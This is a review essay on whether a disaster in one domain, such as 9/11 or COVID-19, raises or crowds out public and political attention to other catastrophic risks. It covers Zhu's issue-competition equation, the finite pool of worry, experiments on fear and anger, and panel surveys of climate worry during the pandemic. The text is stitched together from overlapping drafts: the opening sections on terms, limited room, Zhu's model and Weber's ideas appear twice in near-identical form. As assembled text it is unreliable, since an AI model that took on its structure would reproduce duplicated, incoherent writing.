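# Does a disaster in one domain raise or crowd out attention to other catastrophic risks?

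## The question, the terms and three possible answers

A catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill or ruin people on a very large, even global, scale, such as nuclear war, a severe pandemic or the loss of control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Specialists mostly handle such dangers in separate domains, such as terrorism, infectious disease and nuclear power, each with its own experts, agencies and laws. But the same voters, news editors and legislators deal with all of these domains, so a disaster in one can change how a country treats dangers that had no part in it. Psychologists, media researchers and political scientists have studied this since the 1980s, and they disagree on whether the other dangers get more attention or less.

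Two American episodes suggest opposite answers. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 (9/11), emergency managers, the officials who prepare cities and states for disasters, said that preparing for terrorism displaced preparing for earthquakes. The political scientist Thomas Birkland took a similar view in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009). After COVID-19, however, Congress ordered an assessment of every global catastrophic risk, including supervolcanoes, so the pandemic seems to have raised attention to other risks. Neither episode proves much alone, because the emergency managers had their own programmes to defend and ordering an assessment takes a legislature little effort.

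The question has three possible answers. Crowding out means that a disaster in one domain reduces the worry, attention, law-making or money that people give to another. Spillover means that the disaster increases them. Containment means that the effects stay inside the domain where the disaster happened. Each answer has a mechanism behind it, and some of these mechanisms could operate at the same time.

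### Limited room

The case for crowding out begins with the scarcity of public attention. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988) described problems as competing for this attention in "public arenas". *The rise and fall of global health issues* (Smith, Shiffman and colleagues, 2021) lists some of these arenas, including the news media, the branches of government, research communities, religious groups and professional societies. Each arena has a carrying capacity, meaning the number of problems it can hold at once. Newspapers, for example, have limited space, and broadcasters have limited air time. Hilgartner and Bosk also held that problems need sustained drama to keep their place, which would put dangers that have not happened yet at a disadvantage.

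Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, made this into an explicit zero-sum theory in which one issue rises on the public agenda only at the expense of others. A typical American network newscast of the time ran for about 22 minutes without commercials and had room for 12 to 15 stories, while *The New York Times* put seven or eight on its front page. Zhu considered whether new channels, such as CNN's 24-hour news, would make room for more issues, but thought they would do little for the audience, who still had 24 hours in a day and could follow only a few things at once. Even when pollsters let respondents name as many issues as they wished, people named at most four or five on average. This evidence is a bit weak, since people may stop there because the interview bores them. Phones have since loosened the front page's limit on stories a good deal, but people still have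 the same number of hours in a day.

Zhu also wrote the competition down as an equation. Take two issues, pandemics and terrorism. Let P be the percentage of the public who name pandemics as the country's most important problem, and Q the percentage who name terrorism. Let M be the number of news stories about pandemics and N the number about terrorism. With everything on the right-hand side taken from the previous period, the change in P is:

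ΔP = (b × M × Q) − (c × N × P)

The constants b and c measure how strongly news shifts people's concern from one risk to the other. The first bracket represents recruitment, in which pandemic stories reach people concerned about terrorism and convert some of them. The second represents defection, in which terrorism stories convert some of the people concerned about pandemics.

Suppose b and c are both 0.005, 10% of people name pandemics, 20% name terrorism, and each subject gets five stories a week. The share naming pandemics, P, gains 0.5 points and loses 0.25 in a week, so it rises slightly. If a terrorist attack then brings 60 stories about terrorism the next week, P still gains 0.5 points but loses 3, falling from 10% to 7.5%. Nobody in this example has become less worried about pandemics. P falls because each person can name only one *most important* problem, and the attack changed some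 people's answer.

Zhu allowed for exceptions. In nature some species ignore each other and some live in symbiosis, and the same may be true of issues. News about a war, for example, can raise concern about a recession, because reporters covering the war speculate about its effect on the economy. Thirty years later, *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) still described it as unsettled whether public issues mainly compete or mainly cooperate.

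The psychologist Elke Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, proposed a parallel idea about emotion rather than attention, the finite pool of worry. When worry about one risk goes up, concern about other risks goes down, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry". Weber credited the idea to a 1991 paper by Linville and Fischer and used it to caution climate campaigners that frightening people about warming may make them care less about something else that matters. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, considered it alongside a second hypothesis, the finite pool of attention, in which attending to one threat displaces attention to others. Attention to a risk can fall without worry about it falling. For example, a nurse in the spring of 2020 might have stopped reading about climate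 change but remained as worried about it as the year before.

Worry scores may also fall because people start using the scale differently. Someone who rates their worry about floods at 8 out of 10 in August may rate it at 6 after an attack in September, even if they fear floods as much as before, because the attack has changed their idea of what a 10 feels like.

Weber describes another habit that could produce crowding out, the single action bias. People who worry about a risk tend to take one protective step and then stop, as though that step had ended the worry, even when taking several would be wiser. Weber's examples are farmers and radiologists. If legislators behave the same way, one big security law might leave them feeling that they have dealt with safety in general. This extends a finding about individuals to institutions, so I consider it only a possibility.

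## The question, the terms and three possible answers

A catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill or ruin people on a very large, even global, scale, such as nuclear war, a severe pandemic or the loss of control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Specialists mostly handle such dangers in separate domains, such as terrorism, infectious disease and nuclear power, each with its own experts, agencies and laws. But the same voters worry about every domain, the same editors choose what goes on the front page, and the same legislators vote on all the budgets. A disaster in one domain can therefore change how a country treats dangers in other domains. Psychologists, media researchers and political scientists have studied this in different ways since the 1980s, and they disagree on whether the other dangers gain or lose attention.

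After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 (9/11), US emergency managers, the officials who prepare cities and states for disasters, said that preparing for terrorism had displaced preparing for earthquakes. The political scientist Thomas Birkland took a similar view in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009). After COVID-19, Congress ordered an assessment of every global catastrophic risk, including supervolcanoes. So the attacks seem to have reduced attention to earthquakes, while the pandemic seems to have increased attention to supervolcanoes. Neither episode is strong evidence on its own, because the emergency managers had programmes of their own to defend and ordering an assessment takes a legislature little effort.

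There are three possible answers. Crowding out means that a disaster in one domain reduces the worry, attention, law-making or money that people give to another. Spillover means that the disaster increases them. Containment means that the disaster affects only its own domain and leaves the others unchanged. Each answer has its own mechanisms, and several mechanisms could operate at the same time.

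### Limited room

The case for crowding out starts from the idea that public attention is a scarce resource for which problems compete, as the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988) argued in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*. They called the places where this competition happens public arenas. *The rise and fall of global health issues* (Smith, Shiffman and colleagues, 2021) lists some of these, including the news media, the branches of government, research communities, religious groups and professional societies. Every arena has a carrying capacity, meaning the number of problems it can hold at once, because resources such as column inches and air time are limited. On Hilgartner and Bosk's account, problems also need sustained drama to keep their place, which puts dangers that have not happened yet at a disadvantage.

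Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, made this into an explicit zero-sum theory in which one issue rises on the public agenda only at the expense of others. A typical American network newscast of the time ran for about 22 minutes without commercials and had room for 12 to 15 stories. *The New York Times* put seven or eight on its front page. Zhu considered whether new channels, such as CNN's 24-hour news, would make room for more issues, but thought they would make little difference to the audience, who still had 24 hours in a day and could follow only a few issues at once. Even when pollsters let people name as many issues as they wished, they named four or five at most, on average, though this evidence is somewhat weak because people may stop when they get bored with the interview. Phones have since given people access to much more news than a front page can hold,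 but have not given them more hours in which to follow it.

Zhu also wrote the competition down as an equation. Take two issues, pandemics and terrorism. Let P be the percentage of the public who name pandemics as the country's most important problem, and Q the percentage who name terrorism. Let M be the number of news stories about pandemics and N the number about terrorism. With everything on the right-hand side taken from the previous period, the change in P is:

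ΔP = (b × M × Q) − (c × N × P)

The constants b and c measure how strongly news shifts people's concern from one risk to the other. The first bracket represents recruitment, in which pandemic stories lead some people who had been concerned about terrorism to worry about the pandemic instead. The second represents defection, in which terrorism stories shift some people's concern from the pandemic to terrorism.

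Suppose, for illustration, that b and c are both 0.005, that 10% of people name pandemics and 20% name terrorism, and that each subject gets five stories a week. Pandemics gain 0.5 points and lose 0.25, so P rises to 10.25%. Now suppose that terrorists attack and the news carries 60 stories about terrorism in a week. Starting from the same 10%, pandemics still gain 0.5 points but lose 3, so P falls to 7.5%. P falls even though nobody in this example has become less worried about pandemics, because each person can name only one *most important* problem and some people switched from pandemics to terrorism after the attack.

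Zhu allowed for exceptions, since some issues may have no effect on each other and some may benefit each other, as species do in nature. For example, news about a war can raise concern about a recession, because reporters covering the war speculate about its economic effects. Thirty years later, in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, Peng and Zhu (2022) still described it as unsettled whether public issues mainly compete or mainly cooperate.

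In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, the psychologist Elke Weber (2006) proposed a finite pool of worry. When worry about one risk goes up, concern about other risks goes down, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry". Weber credited the idea to a 1991 paper by Linville and Fischer and meant it as a caution to climate campaigners, since frightening people about warming may make them care less about something else that matters. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) considers a second hypothesis alongside it, the finite pool of attention, in which attending to one threat displaces attention to others. Attention to a risk can fall without worry about it falling too. A nurse in the spring of 2020, for example, might have stopped reading about climate change but remained as worried about it as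 the year before.

Worry scores may also fall because people start using the scale differently. Someone who rates their worry about floods at 8 out of 10 in August may rate it at 6 after an attack in September, even if they fear floods as much as before, because the attack has changed what they count as a 10.

Weber describes another possible cause of crowding out, the single action bias. People who worry about a risk tend to take one protective step and then stop, as though that step had relieved their worry, even where several steps would be wiser. Weber's cases are farmers and radiologists. If legislators behave the same way, passing one big security law might leave them feeling that they have dealt with safety in general. Extending the bias from individuals to institutions is a big leap, so this is only a possibility.

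### Fear, lessons and equipment that travel

Feelings could just as well have the opposite effect. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Hsee and colleagues, 2001), which Weber also co-wrote, proposed that much of how people judge risk is emotional, rather than purely a matter of working out consequences and their likelihood. If so, a bad feeling caused by one danger may spread to judgments of unrelated dangers, which psychologists call affect generalization. For example, a woman who has spent the evening watching footage of an attack may treat her lingering dread as information about how likely a flood is.

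The finite pool of worry and affect generalization both treat worry as largely a feeling, but they imply opposite changes in worry about other risks. The two effects may also differ in how long they last. A mood fades in hours or days, whereas a legislature needs months to pass a law, so a brief feeling of dread may not be able to lead to legislation on its own.

Lessons last longer. A disaster exposes failures, and officials may draw conclusions from it that apply elsewhere. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, distinguish instrumental learning, which concerns whether particular policy tools work, from social learning, which concerns how people frame a problem and what they think causes it. The distinction matters for spillover because the lesson that airport screeners missed the knives is about airports, while the lesson that the government ignores rare events until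 they happen applies to nearly every catastrophic risk. Which lesson a country draws from the same attack depends on who explains it afterwards. DeLeo and colleagues also warn that a new law doesn't prove anyone learned anything, since many such laws only send more money to existing programmes.

The third route is through shared resources, and it needs neither fear nor insight. Hospitals with spare beds, radios that work across agencies and laboratories that can test samples quickly are useful in almost any emergency. Money that a legislature approves after an epidemic can therefore protect people from an earthquake, even if no legislator had earthquakes in mind. When emergency planners deliberately prepare for needs common to many kinds of disaster, instead of planning for each one separately, they call it the all-hazards approach. The benefit depends on what the money buys, because a bomb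 detector does nothing for a flooded town. Not everyone accepts the approach. The essay *Changing Homeland Security* lists at least seven definitions of "homeland security", including terrorism and all hazards, and treats them as rivals for money and space on the agenda.

Writers on AI and other emerging technologies often place hope in a related idea, the warning shot. In the looser and more common sense, a warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of the worst case, that makes a larger future danger believable. *Examples of Warning Signs* (AI Impacts, 2023) quotes a stricter definition that only a global catastrophe meets. People usually have in mind an event in the same domain, such as a small AI accident that makes a large one easier to imagine. Whether a pandemic could serve as a warning shot for AI is a question about spillover.

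### Buffers between domains

Most policy work gets little news coverage. A policy subsystem consists of the committees, agencies and interest groups that handle one area of policy from day to day. The US subsystem for earthquakes is roughly a few congressional subcommittees, some federal research and building-safety programmes, and the engineers who write building codes. They have their own statutes and annual budget cycle, and most of them still have the same job the day after a terrorist attack.

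This is the mechanism behind containment. *Widespread Policy Disruption* (May, Sapotichne and Workman, 2009) describes subsystems as buffers against shocks that hit many policy areas at once. Baumgartner and Jones had an earlier, similar idea, the "policy monopoly", which Signé (2026) summarises in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*. In a policy monopoly, a small set of actors controls both how people define an issue and who gets a say in it, and policy can stand still for decades until outsiders find a way in. This kind of buffer protects the earthquake programme's budget from being diverted elsewhere, but it also keeps out lessons that the programme might have learned from an attack or an epidemic.

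Containment is hard to establish because crowding out and spillover can offset each other. If crowding out cuts a programme's budget by a tenth and spillover restores that amount, the budget looks as though the disaster had no effect on it.

### Focusing events and policy windows

The steps between a disaster and a law help to explain why worry and legislation so often diverge. In a 1984 book, the political scientist John Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that calls attention to a problem. Kingdon thought such events could "simply bowl over everything standing in the way" on the agenda. Birkland later made the definition more precise. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, define a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of worse harm, mainly affects a particular place or community, and becomes known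 to the public and policymakers at practically the same moment. They call it "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract. They give the example of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

Kingdon argues that an event like this acts on only one of three streams that run through politics more or less independently. The problem stream consists of conditions that people think government should address. The policy stream consists of proposals from experts and officials, some of them worked out years before anyone asked. The politics stream consists of elections, party strength, interest groups and the national mood. A policy window is the short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable mood coincide, making major change possible. Most windows close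 unused because attention moves on before anyone has a workable proposal ready.

Signé adds two qualifications from later research. First, whether a focusing event opens a window depends on whether the public already cared about the domain, whether the causes are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. Second, getting an issue onto the agenda does not guarantee that a law will pass. Herweg and colleagues therefore split Kingdon's window into an agenda window, from which a proposal emerges, and a decision window, in which supporters have to overcome vetoes and win enough votes from the parties.

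None of this determines in advance which of the three answers will hold. Suppose a pandemic opens a window for legislation. Pandemic bills may take up all the available floor time, so that a nuclear safety bill has to wait for another year. Or supporters of nuclear safety may persuade the pandemic bill's sponsors to widen it to cover other emergencies, and get their law sooner than they would have otherwise. Or the health committees may pass a proposal they already had ready, without affecting any other subsystem. The outcome depends largely on who already had a bill drafted.

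### Four outcomes

The phrase "concern about other risks" is therefore too broad, because it covers worry, attention, law and money. Worry is what people feel, and researchers mostly measure it by asking them. Attention is the time and space given to a risk, in news stories, online searches, speeches and days of legislative hearings. Law means bills that pass, and money means budgets and what agencies spend. The table shows what each answer implies for the risks the disaster did *not* touch, compared with what would have happened without the disaster.

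| | Worry | Attention | Law | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | People fear other dangers less | Other dangers get fewer stories and hearing days | Bills on other dangers stall | Other budgets end up smaller |
| Spillover | People fear other dangers more | Other dangers get more stories and hearing days | New laws reach beyond the domain of the disaster, or legislators copy them elsewhere | Other budgets, or budgets for general-purpose capacity, grow |
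| Containment | Fear of other dangers stays the same | Coverage of other dangers stays the same | New laws cover only the domain of the disaster | New money goes only to the domain of the disaster |

A real disaster may fit different rows for different outcomes. It could raise worry about every danger while newspapers cover only its own, and it could deprive a related programme of hearings while bringing in the money for half its equipment. The mechanisms also affect some outcomes more than others. A finite pool of worry bears directly on the first column and only indirectly on the last. Hearing time has a hard limit, whereas governments can borrow, so a fixed total probably constrains money least, at least in the year of the disaster.

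### Shares, and the year that did not happen

When a government borrows to increase spending on one risk, the other risks' shares of spending fall even if their budgets stay the same, so shares can mislead as a measure of crowding out. Suppose a government spends 10 billion dollars a year on catastrophic risks, of which 2 billion, or 20%, goes to earthquakes. After a terrorist attack, the legislature borrows 6 billion for counter-terrorism and changes nothing else. The total rises to 16 billion and the earthquake share falls to 12.5%, but the earthquake programme can still hire the same people and buy the same seismometers as before.

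The same percentages mean a real loss for hearing days, whose total barely grows because a committee has limited members and time. If a committee holds 100 days of hearings a year and earthquakes fall from 20% of them to 12.5%, earthquakes lose 7.5 days. Because an identical fall in share can mean a real loss or no loss, the first thing to check about any such figure is whether the total could grow.

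Absolute amounts can also mislead. Suppose the legislature was about to raise the earthquake budget from 2 billion to 2.5 billion dollars, but quietly dropped the plan because of the attack. The budget stays at 2 billion, which looks like containment, but the attack has cost the programme half a billion dollars.

All three answers are claims about the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the disaster. The main difficulty with all the evidence is that nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers have to estimate it from the trend beforehand or from places the disaster spared. The error in that estimate can easily be larger than the effect they are looking for.

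Public concern about climate change rose soon after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, came out the following year. AI Impacts judges the spill and the rise in concern to be mostly unrelated, although the timing alone would suggest spillover.

The effect of a large disaster on attention to other risks is harder to isolate because so much else changes at the same time. 9/11 led to wars, and it was followed within weeks by the anthrax letters, which some budgets count as terrorism and others as infectious disease. COVID-19 brought a recession, and it has no clear before and after. DeLeo and colleagues point out that it fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event badly, since experts had expected a pandemic, it was not confined to one place, and it lasted a very long time.

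Experiments get round the problem by using random assignment. If a researcher randomly chooses which volunteers read about an attack and then asks all of them about floods, the answers of those who didn't read about it give a fair picture of what the readers would have said otherwise. However, reading a page about an attack is a much smaller thing than living through one.

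## Experiments on whether fear of one danger spreads to others

Psychologists have tested affect generalization directly, by putting people in a bad mood about one danger and then asking them about unrelated ones.

### A sad story and a list of risks

The psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky ran the classic experiment on this question in *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983). University students read a short newspaper-style report of someone's death from a cause such as leukaemia, fire or murder. They then estimated how often people die from each cause on a list. Students who had read about a death gave higher estimates across the list than students who hadn't.

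The leukaemia story raised estimates for similar and dissimilar risks about equally. Johnson and Tversky had expected similarity to matter, so that the story might raise only the estimates for leukaemia, or raise them most for leukaemia, somewhat less for other cancers and hardly at all for floods. They had already reported the roughly equal rise in a conference paper, Tversky and Johnson (1981), *Affect and the Perception of Risk*. A cheerful story lowered estimates of risks in general.

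If the leukaemia story had worked by reminding students of similar deaths, it should have raised their estimates of cancer deaths much more than their estimates of flood deaths, but it didn't. Mood is a better explanation, since it affects how a person judges whatever they think about next. Taken literally, the result implies that a pandemic should raise people's estimates of asteroid impacts about as much as their estimates of antibiotic-resistant infections. A study of students who had just read about one stranger's death is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The students also estimated frequencies, and a person can raise their guess at the number of flood deaths without being any more afraid of floods.

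### Fear and anger after 9/11

Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued that the kind of bad feeling matters, whereas Johnson and Tversky had treated bad feeling as one thing. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), they found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk while angry people gave optimistic ones. The angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people.

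Their explanation, the appraisal-tendency framework, is that each emotion affects how people judge events. Fear tends to make outcomes seem uncertain and controlled by circumstances, while anger tends to make people feel that they know what happened and can do something about it. These ways of judging can outlast the event that caused the emotion, so someone furious about an attack may also feel more in control of an unrelated problem, such as a flood.

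*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) reports a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. In November 2001, participants took the survey at home on internet-connected televisions, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to an anger, fear or sadness group. Participants first wrote about what in the 9/11 attacks made them feel their assigned emotion most. They then saw a picture and heard an audio clip chosen to strengthen that emotion. The anger group got a celebration of the attacks in an Arab country, the fear group a warning about anthrax and bioterrorism, and the sadness group a pregnant widow mourning her husband. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes the procedure in detail.

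Everyone then judged, from 0% to 100%, how likely eight things were to happen to them and to the average American in the next 12 months. Five items concerned terrorism, such as being hurt in an attack or taking antibiotics for anthrax. The three routine items were getting the flu, being the victim of a violent crime other than terrorism, and dying from any cause. Fear raised the risk estimates and anger lowered them. *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (Carpenter, 2003) reports that the fearful participants were also more pessimistic about being hurt or dying from causes unrelated to terrorism.

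The same disaster could produce spillover or something that looks like crowding out, depending on whether it mainly frightened or mainly angered people. If people worried less about floods after an attack, the cause might be anger rather than a limit on how much they can worry about. Carpenter notes that anger was the dominant response overall, with fear more common among women than among men, and Lerner and colleagues attributed 60 to 80% of the gap between men's and women's risk estimates to differences in emotion. Emotion also affected policy preferences, with angry participants giving more support to deporting foreigners with invalid visas and fearful ones preferring a more conciliatory foreign policy.

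However, the experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show how much of the difference between the groups came from fear and how much from anger. Suppose the fear group puts the chance of some event at 40% and the anger group puts it at 30%. If people in no particular mood would have said 30%, then fear caused the whole difference, but if they would have said 40%, anger did. These cases have different implications for other risks. The experiment also had no group untouched by the disaster. Every participant had lived through 9/11 two months before, so it compares only two ways of remembering the same attack.

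The same survey provides a rough test of whether fear of terrorism spread to other risks. Fischhoff and colleagues compared people living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center with people living further away. Those nearby saw more risk from terrorism, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.10 in size, where 1 would be perfect). For the three routine risks, it was weaker still (0.03) and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Living near the attack apparently made people somewhat more worried about attacks, without clearly changing what they thought about flu or crime. People were not randomly assigned to live near New York, so this is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

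People in that survey who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others, whether or not those involved terrorism. Some people are gloomier than others, or tend to give higher percentages. A positive correlation between two worries in a poll therefore doesn't show that one caused the other.

### Attempts to repeat the result

A year later, in late 2002, the same team induced fear and anger again in part of the sample and got the same results (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005, *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks*). This suggests that a new reminder can revive the effect, but it is little evidence of how long the first effect lasted.

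Independent tests have found less support for the idea that fear spreads. Mandel and Vartanian (2010), in *Bush v. Bin Laden*, added the missing neutral group. They randomly assigned 120 students at the University of Toronto to watch a frightening clip from *Silence of the Lambs*, an infuriating one from *My Bodyguard*, or abstract shapes. Then, in what they believed was a separate study, the students each saw a picture of George W. Bush or Osama bin Laden and rated from 1 to 7 how much of a threat he posed to Canada and the world. The clips worked as intended. Average fear, on a scale from 0 to 8, was 4.6 after the frightening clip and 0.8 after the shapes. But neither fear nor anger changed how threatening the students thought the man was.

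With about 40 people per emotion, this small study would usually have missed any effect smaller than about three-quarters of a point on the seven-point scale, and a real effect could easily be smaller than that. Mandel and Vartanian also concede that asking students to rate their own emotions may have weakened the influence of those emotions on their later responses.

Mandel and Vartanian did find a link between perceived threat and negative feeling of any kind. Each extra point of negative mood after the clip went with 0.16 more points of perceived threat, which shrank to 0.04 once they accounted for how the student felt about the man in the picture. So a bad mood seems to make people feel worse about whatever they look at next, and that feeling then makes it seem more dangerous. If this is right, fear may spread more readily to dangers that involve a recognisable person or villain than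 to those that stir little feeling in most people, such as supervolcanoes, though the study didn't test that.

They also cite Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2006), who used scenarios of terrorism and natural disasters. People who were more frightened by the scenarios judged the risk of death to be higher, but anger made no difference. That would fit the view that fear produced most of the effect in Lerner's experiment.

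The most thorough check is Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, a replication of Lerner and Keltner's 2001 experiments with 780 Americans recruited online. It is a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected the data. The results supported the framework for optimism about risk in general, for positive events and for ambiguous events, but not for negative events, which matter most here. However, the study measured how fearful or angry people are by disposition instead of inducing an emotion, so its result counts against the framework more than against Lerner's 9/11 experiment.

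A frightening event probably makes some unrelated dangers seem worse for a short time. The evidence that anger makes them seem smaller is weaker, because it relies heavily on comparing angry people with frightened people.

### Extinction headlines and present-day harms

Unlike the experiments above, those in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) were designed to test crowding out, although within a single domain. Some critics say that talk about AI causing human extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

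Participants in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines like those in *The New York Times*. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, and how big the impact would be if they happened.

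The extinction headlines did what one would expect to views about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of *immediate* harms were much less tidy:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
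| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing. Hoes and Gilardi corrected it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by luck alone.

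Six of the seven effects are positive, so concern about immediate harms mostly rose a little or stayed the same. The exception is impact in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated present harms as less significant, by 0.42 points out of ten. This fits crowding out, but narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. The third study, the largest, didn't reproduce it, and a calculation from its published figures makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. But the second and third studies differ by more than chance would usually produce. The difference could come from the British participants, or from the rating method, since people in the second study rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind while people in the third rated them all.

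Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right. The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and treats the distraction claim as untrue. The table doesn't fully support that, because it rules out a large distraction effect from a few headlines but not a small one on perceived impact.

The rise in the first study isn't clear evidence of spreading fear either. Someone who reads that AI might wipe out humanity may conclude that AI is powerful, and therefore also more capable of spreading misinformation. That inference requires no fear, and it wouldn't carry over to pandemics or nuclear war. Hoes and Gilardi also came to think that their capability question mixed up likelihood with impact, so they later separated the two.

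Participants in the first study also answered questions about the importance of other societal issues. This is closer to a test across domains, but the article's main analysis covers only capability, likelihood and impact.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) also tested different messages about AI, on 1,063 respondents. It supports the view that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise people's concern, and that extinction is a poor way to mobilise them. But like Hoes and Gilardi, Trippenbach and colleagues tested ways of describing a risk. An experiment closer to the question would show half the participants a realistic report of an AI system shutting down a hospital network, then ask everyone how concerned they are about pandemics, nuclear war and earthquakes.

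### From a few minutes to a real crisis

The most obvious problem with these experiments is that they are brief. ASIS International's *How Do We View Risks* (2010) describes a study in which Leaf Van Boven, a psychologist at the University of Colorado, and colleagues had people read about threats in different places. Most rated the place they had read about last as more threatening, regardless of the facts, but the difference was gone a day later. A real crisis lasts for months and renews the feeling daily, so its effect could be far larger than in the laboratory. It could also be smaller, because people get used to bad news.

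The effects of an induced mood are easy to overinterpret. Carnegie Mellon News' *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism* suggested that fear had probably fed the pessimism behind the economic downturn after 9/11, and that anger had contributed to support for military action. The experiment measured estimates of risk and opinions on policy, but not what people spent or how they voted.

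A questionnaire also removes most of the scarcity that is supposed to cause crowding out. Participants can rate every risk a 10, whereas newspapers and committees can't give every risk full attention. These experiments are therefore a reasonable way to look for spreading fear but a poor way to look for displaced attention. Sisco and colleagues did find that attention to climate change fell during COVID-19, even though worry about it did not.

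## Surveys of public worry after COVID-19 and terrorist attacks

COVID-19 is the best natural test so far of the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis. It frightened people in almost every country within a few weeks, when several research teams were already running surveys about another danger, usually climate change. If worry is finite, worry about climate change should have fallen in 2020, and it should have fallen most among the people most frightened by the virus. The second prediction is more useful because many other events in 2020 could have changed everyone's view of the climate.

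### Asking the same people twice

A pollster can look for a fall in worry by asking 300 people about climate change in 2019 and a different 300 in 2020, but chance alone can put the two percentages as much as eight points apart. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* that the first surveys to look for an effect of COVID-19 were about this size, with 312 Americans and 284 Britons.

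Re-interviewing the same people, known as a panel survey, removes much of this noise. Someone who was gloomy about everything in 2019 is probably still gloomy in 2020, and the gloom cancels out when you subtract one answer from the other. If people's two answers have a correlation of 0.75, the margin of error on the average change is half as wide as with two separate samples of the same size, which is equivalent to having four times as many respondents. Unlike two separate polls, a panel also shows whose worry changed, including whether the people who came to fear the virus are the ones who stopped worrying about the climate.

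Panel surveys still can't show what people would have thought without a pandemic. They also lose members between interviews, and those who leave may differ from those who stay.

Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in late June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change is didn't detectably change. Ratings of how serious it is for "you and your family" fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Respondents became slightly more convinced that climate change is real and that humans cause it. When asked which was the bigger threat to the UK's future, 43% chose COVID-19 and 42% chose climate change. For the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

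The 14 months between the two surveys also included school climate strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires, which might have offset a drop in concern caused by the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, since very few respondents had taken part in the protests and having heard about any of these events didn't predict a change in someone's answers. A bigger weakness is that their questions were about beliefs, and a person can still believe that climate change is serious while worrying about it less.

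Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*, analysed 7,998 members of a Norwegian panel who rated their worry about climate change in January 2020, before the virus had been detected in Norway, and again in January 2021. Among everyone who answered in at least one of the two years, average worry fell slightly, from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. The fall was clear only among people born before 1980.

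The fall in climate worry looks like crowding out, but it was no larger among respondents who worried more about infection. In January 2021, 2,065 of the respondents also rated their worry about catching the coronavirus and about a family member catching it. Those who worried more about infection were, if anything, slightly more worried about the climate (a correlation of about 0.2). The younger respondents, whose climate worry held up, were about as worried about the virus as most older ones.

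Norway had few cases, though, and people there weren't very worried about catching the virus, so there may not have been enough new worry to displace the old. Gregersen and colleagues also asked only about infection, so their analysis would miss the worry of people who feared only for their jobs or were worn out by months of restrictions.

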